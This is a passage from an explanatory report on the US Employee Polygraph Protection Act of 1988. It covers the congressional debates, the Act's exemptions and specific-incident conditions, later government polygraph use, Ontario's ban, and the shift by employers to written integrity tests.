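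The Department of Defense had a stricter form of certification. Its rules set high standards for examiners and limited the questions they could ask. They also made tests voluntary and forbade the department to fire anyone who refused or failed, or to lower their pay or grade. These rules protected people by limiting the consequences of a failed test, which examiner licensing left to the employer.

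### Two plans for a federal ban

Between 1973 and 1988, members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills to ban, restrict or regulate workplace polygraphs. Unions and civil liberties groups pressed for a ban, while examiners, retailers and most other business groups opposed it. Witnesses at the Senate committee's hearing in June 1987 included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the American Medical Association, whose representative said the polygraph could identify honesty or deception only somewhat better than chance. The committee also heard from the president of the American Polygraph Association and from a vice-president of the electronics retailer Circuit City, who spoke for the US Chamber of Commerce.

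Supporters of a ban gave very different estimates of the harm. Williams said in 1985 that 50,000 workers a year lost or were denied jobs through misuse of the polygraph. One witness told the Senate committee that at least 400,000 honest workers a year were wrongly labeled deceptive and suffered for it at work. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah said 320,000 honest people were branded as liars. The highest figure is a fifth of the estimated two million tests a year. That share is close to the false positive rate in the 1983 field studies, so the figure was probably calculated from an assumed error rate. The true number could have been much lower if there were fewer tests, or if employers ignored some of the results.

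Drug wholesalers had a strong reason to want polygraph screening. The National Wholesale Druggists' Association told the House in 1985 that 90 percent of controlled drugs passed through wholesalers and that 80 percent of its members used polygraph tests. Their net profit margin was 1.42 percent, so a wholesaler had to sell about $70 of goods to make up for each dollar stolen. The association supported Derrick's plan for national standards. But by the association's own figures, employees committed only 15 percent of the drug thefts reported to the government from January 1984 to March 1985. Its statement came from Richard Paterson, a wholesaler's security director and a former president of the American Polygraph Association.

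Arguments like this one shaped the House plan. Williams's original bill banned all lie detector tests by private employers, but the version the House passed in 1986 exempted five industries. In 1987 he introduced a new bill, and the House passed it with exemptions for two. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, the bill exempted companies employing security guards or pharmaceutical workers, and firms doing intelligence work for the government. Most other private employers could not test anyone for any reason.

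In the Senate, Hatch and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts first proposed a complete private-sector ban with no industry exemptions, but Congress ended its session before the Senate could vote on it. In December 1987 the two senators proposed a different plan, which distinguished between kinds of test instead of kinds of employer. It banned screening applicants and randomly testing staff but allowed tests about a specific loss, under strict conditions, because the committee had found some evidence of validity only for those tests.

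The Kennedy-Hatch plan divided the opposition. The national associations of bankers, grocers, convenience stores, restaurants, railroads, retail merchants, mass retailers and securities firms all supported it, although they had opposed the House bill. They probably preferred how it treated ordinary employers. Under the House bill, a grocer who found money missing could not test anyone, while a security company could go on screening its applicants. The Kennedy-Hatch plan also barred grocers from using screening tests, but it let them test a suspect.

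The Los Angeles Times reported sponsors' estimates that the Senate bill would ban about 85 percent of existing tests and the House bill 90 percent. The bills differed more in their reasoning than in how many tests they would have banned. The Senate based its plan on the limited scientific evidence, while the House based its exemptions on the damage a dishonest employee could do, which is also relevant. If one thief can release thousands of doses of a dangerous drug, an employer might reasonably accept more false positives to catch that thief. But this argument assumes that screening catches thieves at a useful rate, and the test doesn't become more accurate because a job is high-risk.

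### Objections to a federal ban

Senator Dan Quayle of Indiana did not believe in the polygraph and agreed that it led to many unfair decisions. But in his dissent to the Senate committee's report, he asked why Congress should ban it and not other imperfect methods, such as personality tests, written honesty tests, psychologists' evaluations and an interviewer's personal reaction. The committee had left written psychological tests out of the bill because it had heard few complaints about them and seen little evidence of abuse. Quayle thought it strange to treat a lack of complaints as a sign that a test was sound.

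He had found a weakness in the committee's reasoning. An applicant who loses a job because of a written test may never find out, and so may never complain. If inaccuracy alone justified a ban, Congress would have had to examine most of the ways employers choose staff.

The committee needed a further reason to single out the polygraph, and examiners' treatment of people provided one. Examiners used fear of the machine to get confessions, and they sometimes asked very intrusive questions. Cullen reports that the Coors brewery required employees to say whether they were communists and how much they owed on their homes. But a legislature can ban such questions without banning the test, as Georgia and Virginia did for several topics. The strongest reason for a ban was the combination of harsh treatment and a lack of evidence that screening worked. By this reasoning, Congress could leave written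 tests alone only until someone studied their accuracy and effects as closely.

Quayle also objected to federal control over employment and occupational licensing. The Kennedy-Hatch bill set training standards for examiners who gave the tests it still allowed, whereas states had traditionally licensed everyone from surgeons to barbers. He pointed to newspaper reports that some Maryland doctors had kept their licenses after criminal convictions. Nobody concluded from this that the federal government should license doctors. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who wanted federal action only because states enforced their rules badly. It is a weaker reply to the claim that polygraph screening itself didn't work, because medicine as a whole doesn't face that objection.

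Both dissenters thought that unions could protect workers through collective bargaining. Thurmond cited a union leader's statement that 90 percent of United Food and Commercial Workers agreements prohibited polygraph testing. Quayle cited a trucking agreement that allowed polygraph tests before hiring but not afterward. His example also shows the limits of bargaining, because unions mainly represent people who already have jobs, and about 70 percent of private tests were given to job applicants.

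Thurmond argued mainly that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to Congress, left this matter to the states. He also made a practical case. He counted 44 states with laws on workplace polygraphs, slightly more than the committee did, and 33 that had dealt with the issue since 1980. He argued that states could ban the test where abuses were serious and regulate it where employers used it responsibly, and that legislators could then learn from the different results.

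This argument works best when each state can enforce its own choice. The Maryland salesman shows how a neighboring state could interfere with that choice, and national chains made such interference easier. Congress could have passed a narrower law that stopped employers from using one state's rules to avoid another's, leaving Virginia free to allow screening and Maryland free to restrict it. But that law would have done nothing for applicants in Virginia, and the committee had concluded that screening lacked scientific support everywhere.

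### The votes of 1987 and 1988

The Senate committee approved the Kennedy-Hatch bill by 13 votes to 3 in February 1988, with four Republicans in favor. Quayle and Thurmond then voted against bringing it to the Senate floor. They lost that vote by 74 to 19, according to the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 100th Congress, Second Session* (1988). The Senate passed the bill two days later. By then it also exempted some industries, including armored car companies and security firms, from the ban on screening.

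The Reagan administration opposed the legislation, and some officials threatened a veto. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber of Congress, so the size of each majority mattered.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, first Williams bill, 1986 | 236 | 173 | 58% |
| House, second Williams bill, November 1987 | 254 | 158 | 62% |
| Senate, Kennedy-Hatch plan, March 1988 | 69 | 27 | 72% |
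| House, final compromise, June 1988 | 251 | 120 | 68% |
| Senate, final compromise, June 1988 | 68 | 24 | 74% |

Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists the 1986 result under *99th Congress > House > Vote 481* and the last Senate result under *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 593*. The Los Angeles Times' *Polygraph Tests* (1988) gives the House figure for the final compromise.

Neither of Williams's own bills won two-thirds of the House vote. The compromise narrowly did, although it received three fewer votes in favor than his second bill, because 38 fewer members voted against it. Some of the earlier opponents may have been absent, but the drop is consistent with the support that the Kennedy-Hatch plan had won from employers. Representative George Darden of Georgia, whose state had passed its own detailed rules for examiners in 1985, still said that regulation was "best left up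 to the individual states".

President Reagan signed the bill on June 27, 1988. Stars and Stripes' *Reagan signs Bill severely limiting employers use of lie detectors* (1988) reports that there was no ceremony and that Labor Secretary Ann Dore McLaughlin had said she would ask him to sign.

The editor of the American Polygraph Association's journal blamed the defeat on unions (American Polygraph Association, 1988). The editor wrote that after winning favorable laws in more than 20 states, unions saw national legislation as the quickest way to a ban. This account comes from the losing side and leaves out the research on screening, but it is probably right that unions had to compromise. The final Act allowed screening in a few industries and let other employers test suspects after a specific loss. In states that required examiners to be licensed, the Act also required a license to give the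 tests that private employers could still use.

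## What the 1988 Act forbids and whom it exempts

The stated purpose of the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* is to stop employers from using lie detectors to deny people jobs. The Act took effect on December 27, 1988, and covers nearly every private employer in the United States. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources had estimated that its version of the bill would apply to about 5.7 million businesses and 94 million employees and job applicants.

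### What counts as a lie detector

The Act defines a lie detector by both the type of device and its purpose. The device may be a polygraph, a deceptograph, a voice stress analyzer, a psychological stress evaluator or "any other similar device", whether mechanical or electrical. It counts as a lie detector if someone uses it, or its results, to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual".

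The words "similar device" extend the ban to machines that nobody had invented in 1988. The Senate committee intended this, so that a seller could not escape the ban by marketing a new kind of lie detector. The purpose requirement keeps the definition from covering ordinary equipment. For example, an employer can use a telephone to check an applicant's story, but the definition doesn't cover telephones because, as the committee noted, a telephone is an instrument of communication.

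The Department of Labor's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", from the ban, along with handwriting analysis. A written honesty test has the same purpose as a polygraph test. The law distinguishes them by the device used, not by any finding that written tests are more accurate.

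Machine scoring can make this distinction hard to draw. A computer that marks a questionnaire and prints an honesty score is an electrical device, and employers use its results to judge honesty. The department settled the matter by explicitly excluding such tests, so employers could lawfully use them to continue screening for honesty. Whether AI interviews count as lie detectors is still open to argument under the words "similar device".

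### What employers may not do

An employer may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. This closes a gap in many state laws, which had banned requiring a test but not asking for one. A ban on asking is also easier to enforce than a rule about accuracy, because applicants know when an employer asks them to take a test but usually can't tell whether the result was wrong.

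The Act also forbids employers to use or ask about the results of a test someone else gave. They may not punish anyone for refusing a test, failing one or making a complaint.

Employers also may not use a polygraph as a bluff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer breaks the law by attaching an employee to a polygraph without intending to read it, leaving one in the interview room, or even hinting that one might be used. These rules stop employers from using the machine only to frighten people into confessing.

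The police may still test an employee they suspect of a crime. The employer can report the theft, let the police use its premises and give the employee time off for the test, but it may not pay for the test or receive the result. An employer that hands a theft case to the police, as the one in Pennsylvania did, therefore now gains much less from doing so.

Employees cannot sign away their rights under the Act, except in a written settlement of a complaint or lawsuit they have already brought. This prevents employers from pressing applicants to sign waivers. But Cullen pointed out that it also prevents innocent employees from waiving the rules to clear their names with a test.

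### Penalties, lawsuits and state law

The original maximum civil penalty was $10,000. Inflation adjustments have raised it to $26,262 per violation, and the Department of Labor (2026) kept it there for 2026. This is far more than Maryland's old maximum fine of $100, but still small for a national chain.

Employees and applicants can also sue in federal or state court within three years. A court can order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote them and to pay lost wages and benefits. It can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, which could discourage people with weak cases. Cullen thought the Act's wording was broad enough to allow punitive damages.

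The Act sets a minimum level of protection. A state can still ban all private testing, in which case employers there cannot use the federal exemptions for private business. A union contract can also be stricter than the Act. But looser state rules no longer protect an employer. A state cannot allow most private employers to use the polygraph for screening, and if it lets drug companies test their staff at random, the federal limits still apply.

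### The five exemptions

| Exemption | Whom it allows to be tested | Main condition | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government employers | Their own employees and applicants | None in the Act | The Constitution protects public employees |
| National security contractors | Contractors' staff and consultants in certain defense, intelligence and secret work | Only the federal government may give the test | National security, and strict agency rules |
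| Specific incidents | Employees suspected of involvement in a loss | Access, reasonable suspicion and written notice | Some evidence of validity |
| Security firms | Applicants who would guard important facilities, money or similar assets | The result cannot be the only reason for rejection | The damage a dishonest guard could do |
| Makers and distributors of controlled drugs | Applicants with direct access to the drugs, and current staff during an investigation | The result cannot be the only reason for rejection or dismissal | The damage stolen drugs could do |

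The first two exemptions cover any lie detector, while the other three allow only the polygraph. The government exemption applies to a public body's own employees. A city may test the cleaners it employs, for instance, but if it hires a private cleaning firm, neither the city nor the firm may use this exemption to test the firm's cleaners.

To use the security exemption, a company must earn at least half its revenue from guards, armored cars or alarm systems. A security company that supplies guards to a nuclear plant may therefore use polygraphs to screen applicants for the job, but a power company that hires its own guards for the same plant may not, although a dishonest guard could do just as much damage. Qualifying facilities include power stations and airports, as well as hospitals, large shopping malls, and public schools and libraries where officials require private guards.

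The drug exemption depends on a person's access to the drugs. In a supermarket, the pharmacist has "direct access", so the employer may test applicants for that job. A cleaner who works in the pharmacy usually has only "access", so the employer may test the cleaner only while investigating a particular incident. A clerk at the meat counter normally has neither kind of access, so the exemption does not apply.

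During such an investigation, the employer does not need reasonable suspicion of each person it tests. If someone steals a container of Valium from a drugstore, for example, the store may ask every employee who had access to it to take a test. The theft of cosmetics from the same store would fall under the stricter rules for specific incidents.

Security and drug companies may not reject an applicant solely because of a failed test. Cullen argued that this gives applicants no real protection, because the employer can cite another reason, such as lack of experience. Applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, so they would struggle to prove that the test was the reason.

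### A theft under the specific-incident exemption

If a jewelry store finds an expensive necklace missing from its safe, it must meet several conditions before it can ask an employee to take a polygraph test.

The store must be investigating a specific incident that harmed its business. The missing necklace qualifies, but an unexplained shortage at the annual stock count does not, because the store would be testing people to find out whether a theft had happened at all. Theft from a coworker's handbag doesn't qualify either, because the store has lost nothing.

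The employee must have had access, meaning a chance to cause the loss or help cause it. If a necklace goes missing from a safe, everyone who knew the combination had access, and so did a bookkeeper who could have removed the necklace from the inventory records.

Access alone is normally not enough for reasonable suspicion. In an example from the Department of Labor's rules, an employee who is authorized to open the safe at 9 a.m. is seen opening it at 7:30. That could justify suspicion, but not if the manager had asked the employee to fetch the necklace at 7:30. The store could also suspect an employee who was the only person with the combination, once it had ruled out a break-in and every other explanation.

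This condition makes a failed test much more informative. Suppose ten people know the combination and one is the thief. At the 1983 field averages, a failed test would be right only about a third of the time if the store tested all ten. If it tested only people whom other evidence made 50 percent likely to be guilty, that would rise to about 82 percent.

**Written notice.** The store must give the employee a signed statement that describes the loss, the employee's access and the reasons for suspicion. It cannot just write that a necklace is missing and the employee had access, but it need not name a coworker who provided information. The employee must receive the statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, which leaves time to consult a lawyer or union representative. Someone who receives it at noon on a Friday cannot take the test before noon on Tuesday.

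The examiner must be insured or bonded, hold a license where the state requires one, and spend at least 90 minutes on the test. The employee sees every question beforehand and can stop the test at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sexual behavior or unions. If a doctor states in writing that a medical condition or treatment might cause abnormal reactions, the examiner may not give the test.

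If the employee fails the test, the store must interview them again and give them the questions, the charts and the examiner's written conclusion before taking any action. The examiner may not recommend dismissal, and the store may not dismiss the employee on the result alone.

This last protection is limited because the evidence that justified the test can also serve as the additional evidence for dismissal. The store can use the employee's access to the safe and the early opening for both purposes, even if the employee refuses the test. Statements the employee makes during the examination also count as additional evidence, so the store can still dismiss someone who confesses.

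Cullen wanted courts to interpret this exemption generously. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without proving wrongdoing, so he argued that a polygraph test might save an innocent suspect whom the employer would otherwise fire. That is possible, but some innocent employees would also fail the test.

### A certificate inside a ban

These conditions work as a certification scheme within the ban. They restrict the device, the examiner, the procedure and the use, and an employer who violates even one condition loses the exemption. For example, if the examiner ends the test after 80 minutes, the store has broken the law even if the employee stole the necklace.

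The House had voted against relying on certification alone. It rejected, 242 to 169, a substitute bill that would have let private testing continue under strict federal guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban*.

The employer normally decides whether it has met the conditions for a test, without official approval in advance. It must keep the paperwork for at least three years and may later have to defend its decision to the Department of Labor or a court. However, a security firm needs a ruling in advance if it wants to screen guards for a kind of facility that the rules do not list.

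The conditions also set no accuracy standard. Examiners do not have to use a validated technique or report its error rate. Congress itself judged validity when it allowed specific-incident tests and banned most screening. The conditions mainly protect the employee's rights and rule out the worst tests.

### Evidence, stakes and bargaining

The exemptions make more sense as a compromise between two bills than as the result of one principle. According to Cullen, the final Act kept the House bill but added much of the Senate's, including the specific-incident exemption.

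That exemption rests on better evidence. Congress exempted security firms, drug companies and national security contractors because the stakes were higher, though it had no evidence that screening worked better on guards or pharmacists than on grocery clerks. It excluded government employers partly because the labor committees that wrote the bills had no authority over public agencies or intelligence work and left those decisions to other committees.

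Bargaining helps explain where Congress drew the lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Lie Detector Tests* reports that the House rejected an exemption for banks, 184 to 237. As a result, an armored car company may screen the drivers who carry a bank's cash, but the bank may not screen the staff who count it. This difference is hard to justify by the amount of money at risk.

Government agencies protected their own interests too. *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal CIA memo, told the agency's security director that the bill already contained the agency's exemptions. Staff had indicated that negotiators could address any remaining concerns when they combined the House and Senate versions. The agencies were clearly better placed than most employers to obtain exemptions, though this doesn't show that the exemptions were unjustified.

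### The double standard objection

Senator Quayle thought the Senate committee's bill contradicted itself. It was based on the view that the polygraph was unreliable for screening, he wrote, yet it allowed screening "where screening is important". He asked why the device should be reliable for defense contractors but not for drug companies or firms that protected airports from terrorists. Thurmond also objected to letting public employers use a test that private employers could not.

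Congress later exempted drug and security companies, which addressed part of Quayle's complaint but widened the double standard. Under the final Act, only the federal government, not its contractors, could test people in national security work.

Base rates strengthen his objection, because spies are much rarer than dishonest shop assistants. If one employee in 1,000 were a spy, screening at the 1983 field averages would flag about 220 innocent people for every spy it caught. If 5 percent of job applicants were thieves, it would flag only about four honest applicants for every thief it caught. The Act therefore allows screening in some of the places where a failed test is the weakest evidence of guilt.

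The best defense of the exemptions is that if a spy could do far more than 50 times as much damage as a thief, an agency might accept 50 times as many false alarms for each person it catches. This argument works only if a false alarm does little harm. An agency can reasonably look more closely at 220 loyal employees to catch one spy, but ending their careers would be much harder to justify.

The Senate committee replied that agencies used the polygraph as one part of a thorough investigation and never relied on a result without other evidence. Following this rule would have answered much of the objection, but agencies did not always follow it. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a panel advising the defense secretary and the head of the CIA, reviewed government screening and found that officials had made decisions based on polygraph charts without any admission from the person tested,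 "despite assertions to the contrary" (reprinted in American Polygraph Association, 1994).

The commission also described a CIA study that listed a reduced need for other security measures among the polygraph's benefits. This is a benefit only if the polygraph catches the people those measures would have caught. The commission worried that shrinking budgets might tempt agencies to rely on the polygraph instead of thorough investigations.

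The committee's other reply was that the Constitution protects public employees but not private ones. It cited a 1987 decision in which the Texas Supreme Court held that a state agency's polygraph testing violated its employees' right to privacy. This protection may have justified leaving some public employees out of the Act, but it did not make the test accurate, and it gave little help to applicants at the CIA and the National Security Agency, which both still required applicants to take a polygraph test in 1994.

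### Government testing since 1988

The Joint Security Commission accepted that nobody had established the validity of polygraph screening, but recommended keeping it with better safeguards, mainly because it considered the screening useful. A 1991 government study had found that the polygraph process produced unfavorable information in 70 percent of the cases in which agencies used it. Not every agency agreed that this benefit outweighed the drawbacks, and the State Department refused to use the polygraph for screening at all.

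The double standard came before the Supreme Court in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). An airman accused of using methamphetamine wanted to show a military court that he had passed an Air Force polygraph test, and the government opposed admitting the result even though its own examiner had given the test. The Court voted eight to one to uphold the military rule excluding all polygraph evidence, because experts had reached no consensus about its reliability.

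Justice Clarence Thomas answered that the government mostly used the polygraph for screening and investigations, where the consequences were less severe than at a criminal trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three others, agreed with the result but saw much inconsistency between the government's argument and its heavy use of the test for security decisions. Thomas's answer explains why a court might reject evidence that an investigator finds useful, but not why public and private employers should follow different rules, since a person tested by either may lose a job.

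Screening can expand quickly under an exemption, as it did at the Department of Energy. The department began its first polygraph screening program in March 1999, after intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. The program started with about 800 people, and within months Congress voted to extend it to 13,000 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). Many scientists at the weapons laboratories objected.

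Congress then ordered the department to design a new program that took account of the National Research Council's review. In April 2003 the department proposed to keep screening, arguing that it used a failed test only to trigger further investigation. After criticism from senators, the department's deputy secretary suggested cutting the number of people affected from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

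The final rule, issued in 2006, ended general screening and required a specific cause for each test. Cumming gives an estimate of fewer than 2,300 tests a year. But the specific causes included random selection for a security review, so the department still tested some people nobody suspected of anything. The rule also barred the department from denying someone access to secrets based on a polygraph result alone.

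In the spring of 2025, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI confirmed that they were using polygraphs to look for employees who had leaked to the press. A leak is a specific incident, which should make the questions clearer than in general screening. But the share of guilty people among those tested can still be very low. If 200 people knew the information and one of them leaked it, testing everyone would wrongly flag about 38 people at the 1983 field averages. The Act requires a private employer to have reasonable suspicion of each person before asking for a test, but it places no such condition on the government.

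### Ontario's ban

The Canadian province of Ontario has a ban with far fewer exemptions. Its Employment Standards Act gives employees and applicants the right not to take a lie detector test, and forbids anyone to ask them to. The Act defines these as tests that use a mechanical, electronic or other device to assess a person's credibility. Like the American definition, this can cover new technology but not ordinary written tests.

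The Ontario law has no exemptions for security firms, drug companies or employers investigating a theft. It also protects police officers and police applicants, whom the American Act does not protect. The exception is for criminal investigations, in which the police may ask a person to take a test and the person may agree. A jewelry store in Ontario would therefore have to report the missing necklace to the police or investigate without a polygraph.

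Even Ontario's ban does not remove the double standard in Canada, because the province's employment law does not bind the federal government. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service uses the polygraph to screen its staff.

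## What happened after the ban

Private employers almost certainly gave far fewer polygraph tests after 1988, but nobody seems to have measured the drop. The usual figure, a fall of 85 percent, is a prediction based on the share of private tests that were used for screening, which the bill from the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources would have banned. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, gave 85 percent as the law's effect when the Act was ten months old. The prediction was already slightly out of date, because the final Act let security and drug companies keep screening applicants.

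### How many tests remained

The closest thing to a later count is the Labor Department's estimate of how many tests its polygraph rules cover. The department makes this estimate because federal agencies must work out how much of the public's time their record-keeping rules take. The Department of Labor's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (2008) put the number at 164,000 tests a year. About 85,000 were part of investigations into specific losses, and security and drug companies presumably gave most of the other 79,000.

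How large a fall this represents depends on which estimate for the 1980s is right.

| Tests a year before the Act | Fall implied by 164,000 afterward |
|---|---|
| 2 million (the usual figure) | 92% |
| 500,000 (a civil liberties group) | 67% |
| 300,000 (a federal privacy commission, for 1974) | 45% |

The figure of 164,000 tests a year is not a count either, and is probably an old estimate that officials carried forward. In 2002 the Department of Labor reported 328,000 responses a year under the same rules, which is what 164,000 tests would produce if the employer and the examiner each counted once. The department was still using 164,000 in 2023, though the actual number of tests is unlikely to have stayed the same for 21 years.

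If the figures are roughly right, employers also cut back on tests the Act still allows. They ran about 300,000 specific-incident tests a year before the ban (15 percent of two million) and 85,000 afterward. Legal risk is a more likely reason than paperwork, because an employer that breaks one condition loses the exemption. Paperwork alone is unlikely to explthe drop, since the department's 2008 estimate of its cost works out to about $8 a test.

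### Honest workers and stolen goods

The Senate committee expected its bill to keep 100,000 to 300,000 people a year from wrongly losing a job opportunity, while its witness estimated that 400,000 workers were wrongly labeled. Part of the difference is that the witness counted every test and the committee counted only the harm its bill would prevent. If 85 percent of the witness's cases came from tests the bill banned, the comparable figure would be 340,000.

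Both depend on the estimate of two million tests. Suppose that 5 percent of the people screened were dishonest and that the tests performed as well as the 1983 field averages. Banning 1.7 million screening tests would spare about 308,000 honest people a failed result. But if employers gave only 500,000 tests a year, the ban would spare about 77,000, which is below the low end of the committee's range. The number of jobs lost would be lower still, since some employers must have hired people who failed.

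A ban mostly changes who gets the job, because a store that rejects an honest applicant usually hires someone else. So the committee's figure doesn't mean that 100,000 more people found work. The ban still made hiring fairer, and applicants who would have passed also escaped an unpleasant interrogation.

Employers had warned that a ban would cost them money. The committee replied that it had received no evidence of greater losses from employee theft in states with a total ban and had found no related difference in consumer prices. This is weak support for the ban, because the committee cited no measurements of losses in either group of states. Reliable measurements may not have existed. *To Catch a Thief* (Hanson, 1991) quotes a 1982 study for the National Institute of Justice that found "little reliable data" on employee theft. The states also differed in other ways, and some employers in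 ban states sent people across state lines for tests.

Still, the lack of evidence for a difference in losses is some reason to doubt there was one. Chains with stores both in states that banned polygraphs and in states that allowed them could have compared their losses, and retailers who opposed a ban had every reason to show Congress any difference they found.

Some employers later reported lower losses after they replaced the polygraph with a written test. In one such study, the biggest drop came in the first two months. A new hiring test can't work that fast, because most of the staff were hired before it was introduced. Something else must have changed, perhaps the managers' attention to theft.

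### The tests that replaced the polygraph

Employers still wanted to know whom they could trust. Cross lists the alternatives they were exploring in 1989: more background and reference checks, prerecorded telephone interviews, and written honesty tests, usually called integrity tests, which the Act did not restrict.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) describes two kinds of integrity test. Overt tests include direct questions about theft, such as "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" The other kind has a disguised purpose and includes questions about how often applicants blush or whether they make their beds. Employers mostly gave integrity tests to applicants for less skilled jobs, such as store clerk.

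Hanson reports that the polygraph examiner John Reid developed the best-known early integrity test in the late 1940s and first checked it against polygraph results. Other examiners later wrote integrity tests for use in states that restricted the polygraph. Employers in those states were therefore already switching to integrity tests, and the federal Act gave employers everywhere a reason to do so.

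The office estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used integrity tests. It reported a widely held belief that the ban had increased their use, but gave no figures from before and after. By 1990, according to a press estimate that Hanson cites, employers were giving about five million integrity tests a year, more than twice the usual estimate for polygraph tests at their peak. Price must have helped, since an integrity test cost $6 to $15 and a polygraph test cost $40 to $50.

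### What five studies of theft found

To see whether the tests predicted theft, the office looked for studies in which an employer had tested applicants, hired them regardless of their scores, and later recorded who was caught stealing. It found five such studies, all conducted by test publishers in grocery, department and convenience stores.

| Study | People tested | Failed the test | Caught, of those who failed | Caught, of those who passed | Wrongly classified |
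|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 238 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 3,790 | 2,220 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 527 | 354 | 7.9% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 61 | 11 | 27.3% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 801 | 329 | 3.3% | 2.1% | 40.9% |

The last column treats everyone not caught as honest. Study 4 looks best, but it includes only six people whom the employer caught stealing or disciplined for mishandling cash or goods, and three of them had passed.

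In every study, people who failed were more likely to be caught than people who passed. Across the five studies, 133 of the 3,152 people who failed were caught (4.2 percent), compared with 35 of the 2,506 who passed (1.4 percent). The tests therefore seem to have had some predictive value. But they failed more than half of the people who took them, and about 96 percent of those who failed were never caught stealing. If 3 percent of people were guilty, the same share as were caught in these studies, a polygraph that matched the 1983 field averages would be right about 12 percent of the time when it flagged someone, and no one had shown that polygraphs were that accurate in hiring.

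In response to these numbers, the test publishers made the good point that most theft goes undetected. If the employer in study 2 caught only one thief in ten, and was equally likely to catch thieves who had passed and thieves who had failed, then 750 of the 2,220 people who failed would be thieves, and a failed test would be right 34 percent of the time instead of 3.4 percent. However, nobody knows the real detection rate. It may also differ between the groups, for example if thieves clever enough to pass the test are also better at avoiding getting caught.

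Because of this problem, publishers turned to behavior that is easier to observe, such as absence and dismissal. One hotel study followed 169 applicants, all of whom were hired. Of the 53 who failed the test, 70 percent had left or lost their jobs by the end of the study, compared with 42 percent of the 116 who passed. The difference is clearer, but people leave hotel jobs for many reasons unrelated to honesty.

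The office concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor ruled out the claim that integrity tests predict dishonesty, and that it was too weak to justify relying on the tests for that purpose.

### The publishers' reply and later reviews

In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) criticized the office's report as scientifically flawed. They wrote that the office had overlooked most of the research, underestimated the cost of theft, failed to consult major users of the tests and held integrity tests to a higher standard than other hiring tests. Jones was an executive at London House, the largest publisher of integrity tests.

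Jones and his co-authors' complaint about the standard is partly fair, since employers rely on interviews and references without asking for studies of whether these catch thieves. But they also said the office had concluded that no better alternative existed. The office had in fact attributed that opinion to one psychologist, and said there was too little research comparing methods to draw any firm conclusion.

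Two large reviews have since combined the research on integrity tests. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) gathered 665 results covering more than 570,000 people and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would make integrity tests one of the better hiring tools. The review also found that the tests predicted theft, absence and other misconduct.

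In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) applied stricter inclusion rules and kept 104 studies. They estimated the tests' validity for predicting job performance at only 0.15. The estimate was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others, which supports the office's worry about who had done the research.

The 2012 review estimated an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work, but the result depended heavily on how researchers learned about the misconduct. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own behavior and 0.15 when the information came from employers' records. Self-reports include misconduct that no employer detects, so the higher figure might be nearer the truth. But someone who admits to taking things on the test will probably also admit it in a later survey, which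 would raise the correlation even if the test predicted nothing new. Publishers disputed this review too, in a reply whose authors again included Jones, Arnold and Harris.

The newer evidence is more favorable to integrity tests than the office's review was. It gives good reason to think the tests predict misconduct better than chance, which nobody had established for polygraph screening. But with a correlation of 0.15, or even 0.32, a great many honest people still fail.

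### Whether workers were better off

Applicants were better off in some ways with a questionnaire than with a polygraph, because it involves no sensors, no bluffing and no interrogator trying to get a confession. In research by a test publisher's employees, only 11 percent of job applicants called an integrity test an invasion of privacy. But applicants who want the job may not say what they think, and 42 percent of college students in another study agreed that a similar test was an invasion of privacy.

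The effect on hiring is much less clear. Between 30 and 60 percent of people fail an integrity test, depending on the test and where the employer sets the cutoff. Five million tests a year would therefore produce at least 1.5 million failures. The polygraph screening tests that Congress banned would have produced about 380,000, assuming 1.7 million tests, a 5 percent base rate and the 1983 averages. These numbers are rough, publishers advised employers not to decide on the score alone, and some of the written tests were also in use before the ban. Still, the number of honest applicants who failed an honesty test was quite possibly higher after the Act than before it.

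The office also pointed out that an honest person may fail integrity tests repeatedly. The tests are reliable, meaning that a person who takes one twice will probably get a similar score. If many employers use similar tests, an honest applicant who fails one may therefore fail the others too. By contrast, when an interviewer misjudges an honest applicant, the next interviewer may not make the same mistake. A reformed thief who admits to past theft may also keep failing, while one who lies may pass.

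An applicant who fails an integrity test will seldom know what went wrong, because publishers advised employers not to tell applicants their scores. This supports Senator Quayle's doubt that a lack of complaints showed the tests were sound. Hanson asked whether Congress would follow the polygraph law with an "Employee Integrity Test Protection Act", but Congress never did.

On balance, workers gained from the Act because it ended a harsh and unproven form of screening. But accuracy probably improved less than supporters expected, because many employers replaced the polygraph with a cheaper test that also rejected many honest people.

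### Enforcement

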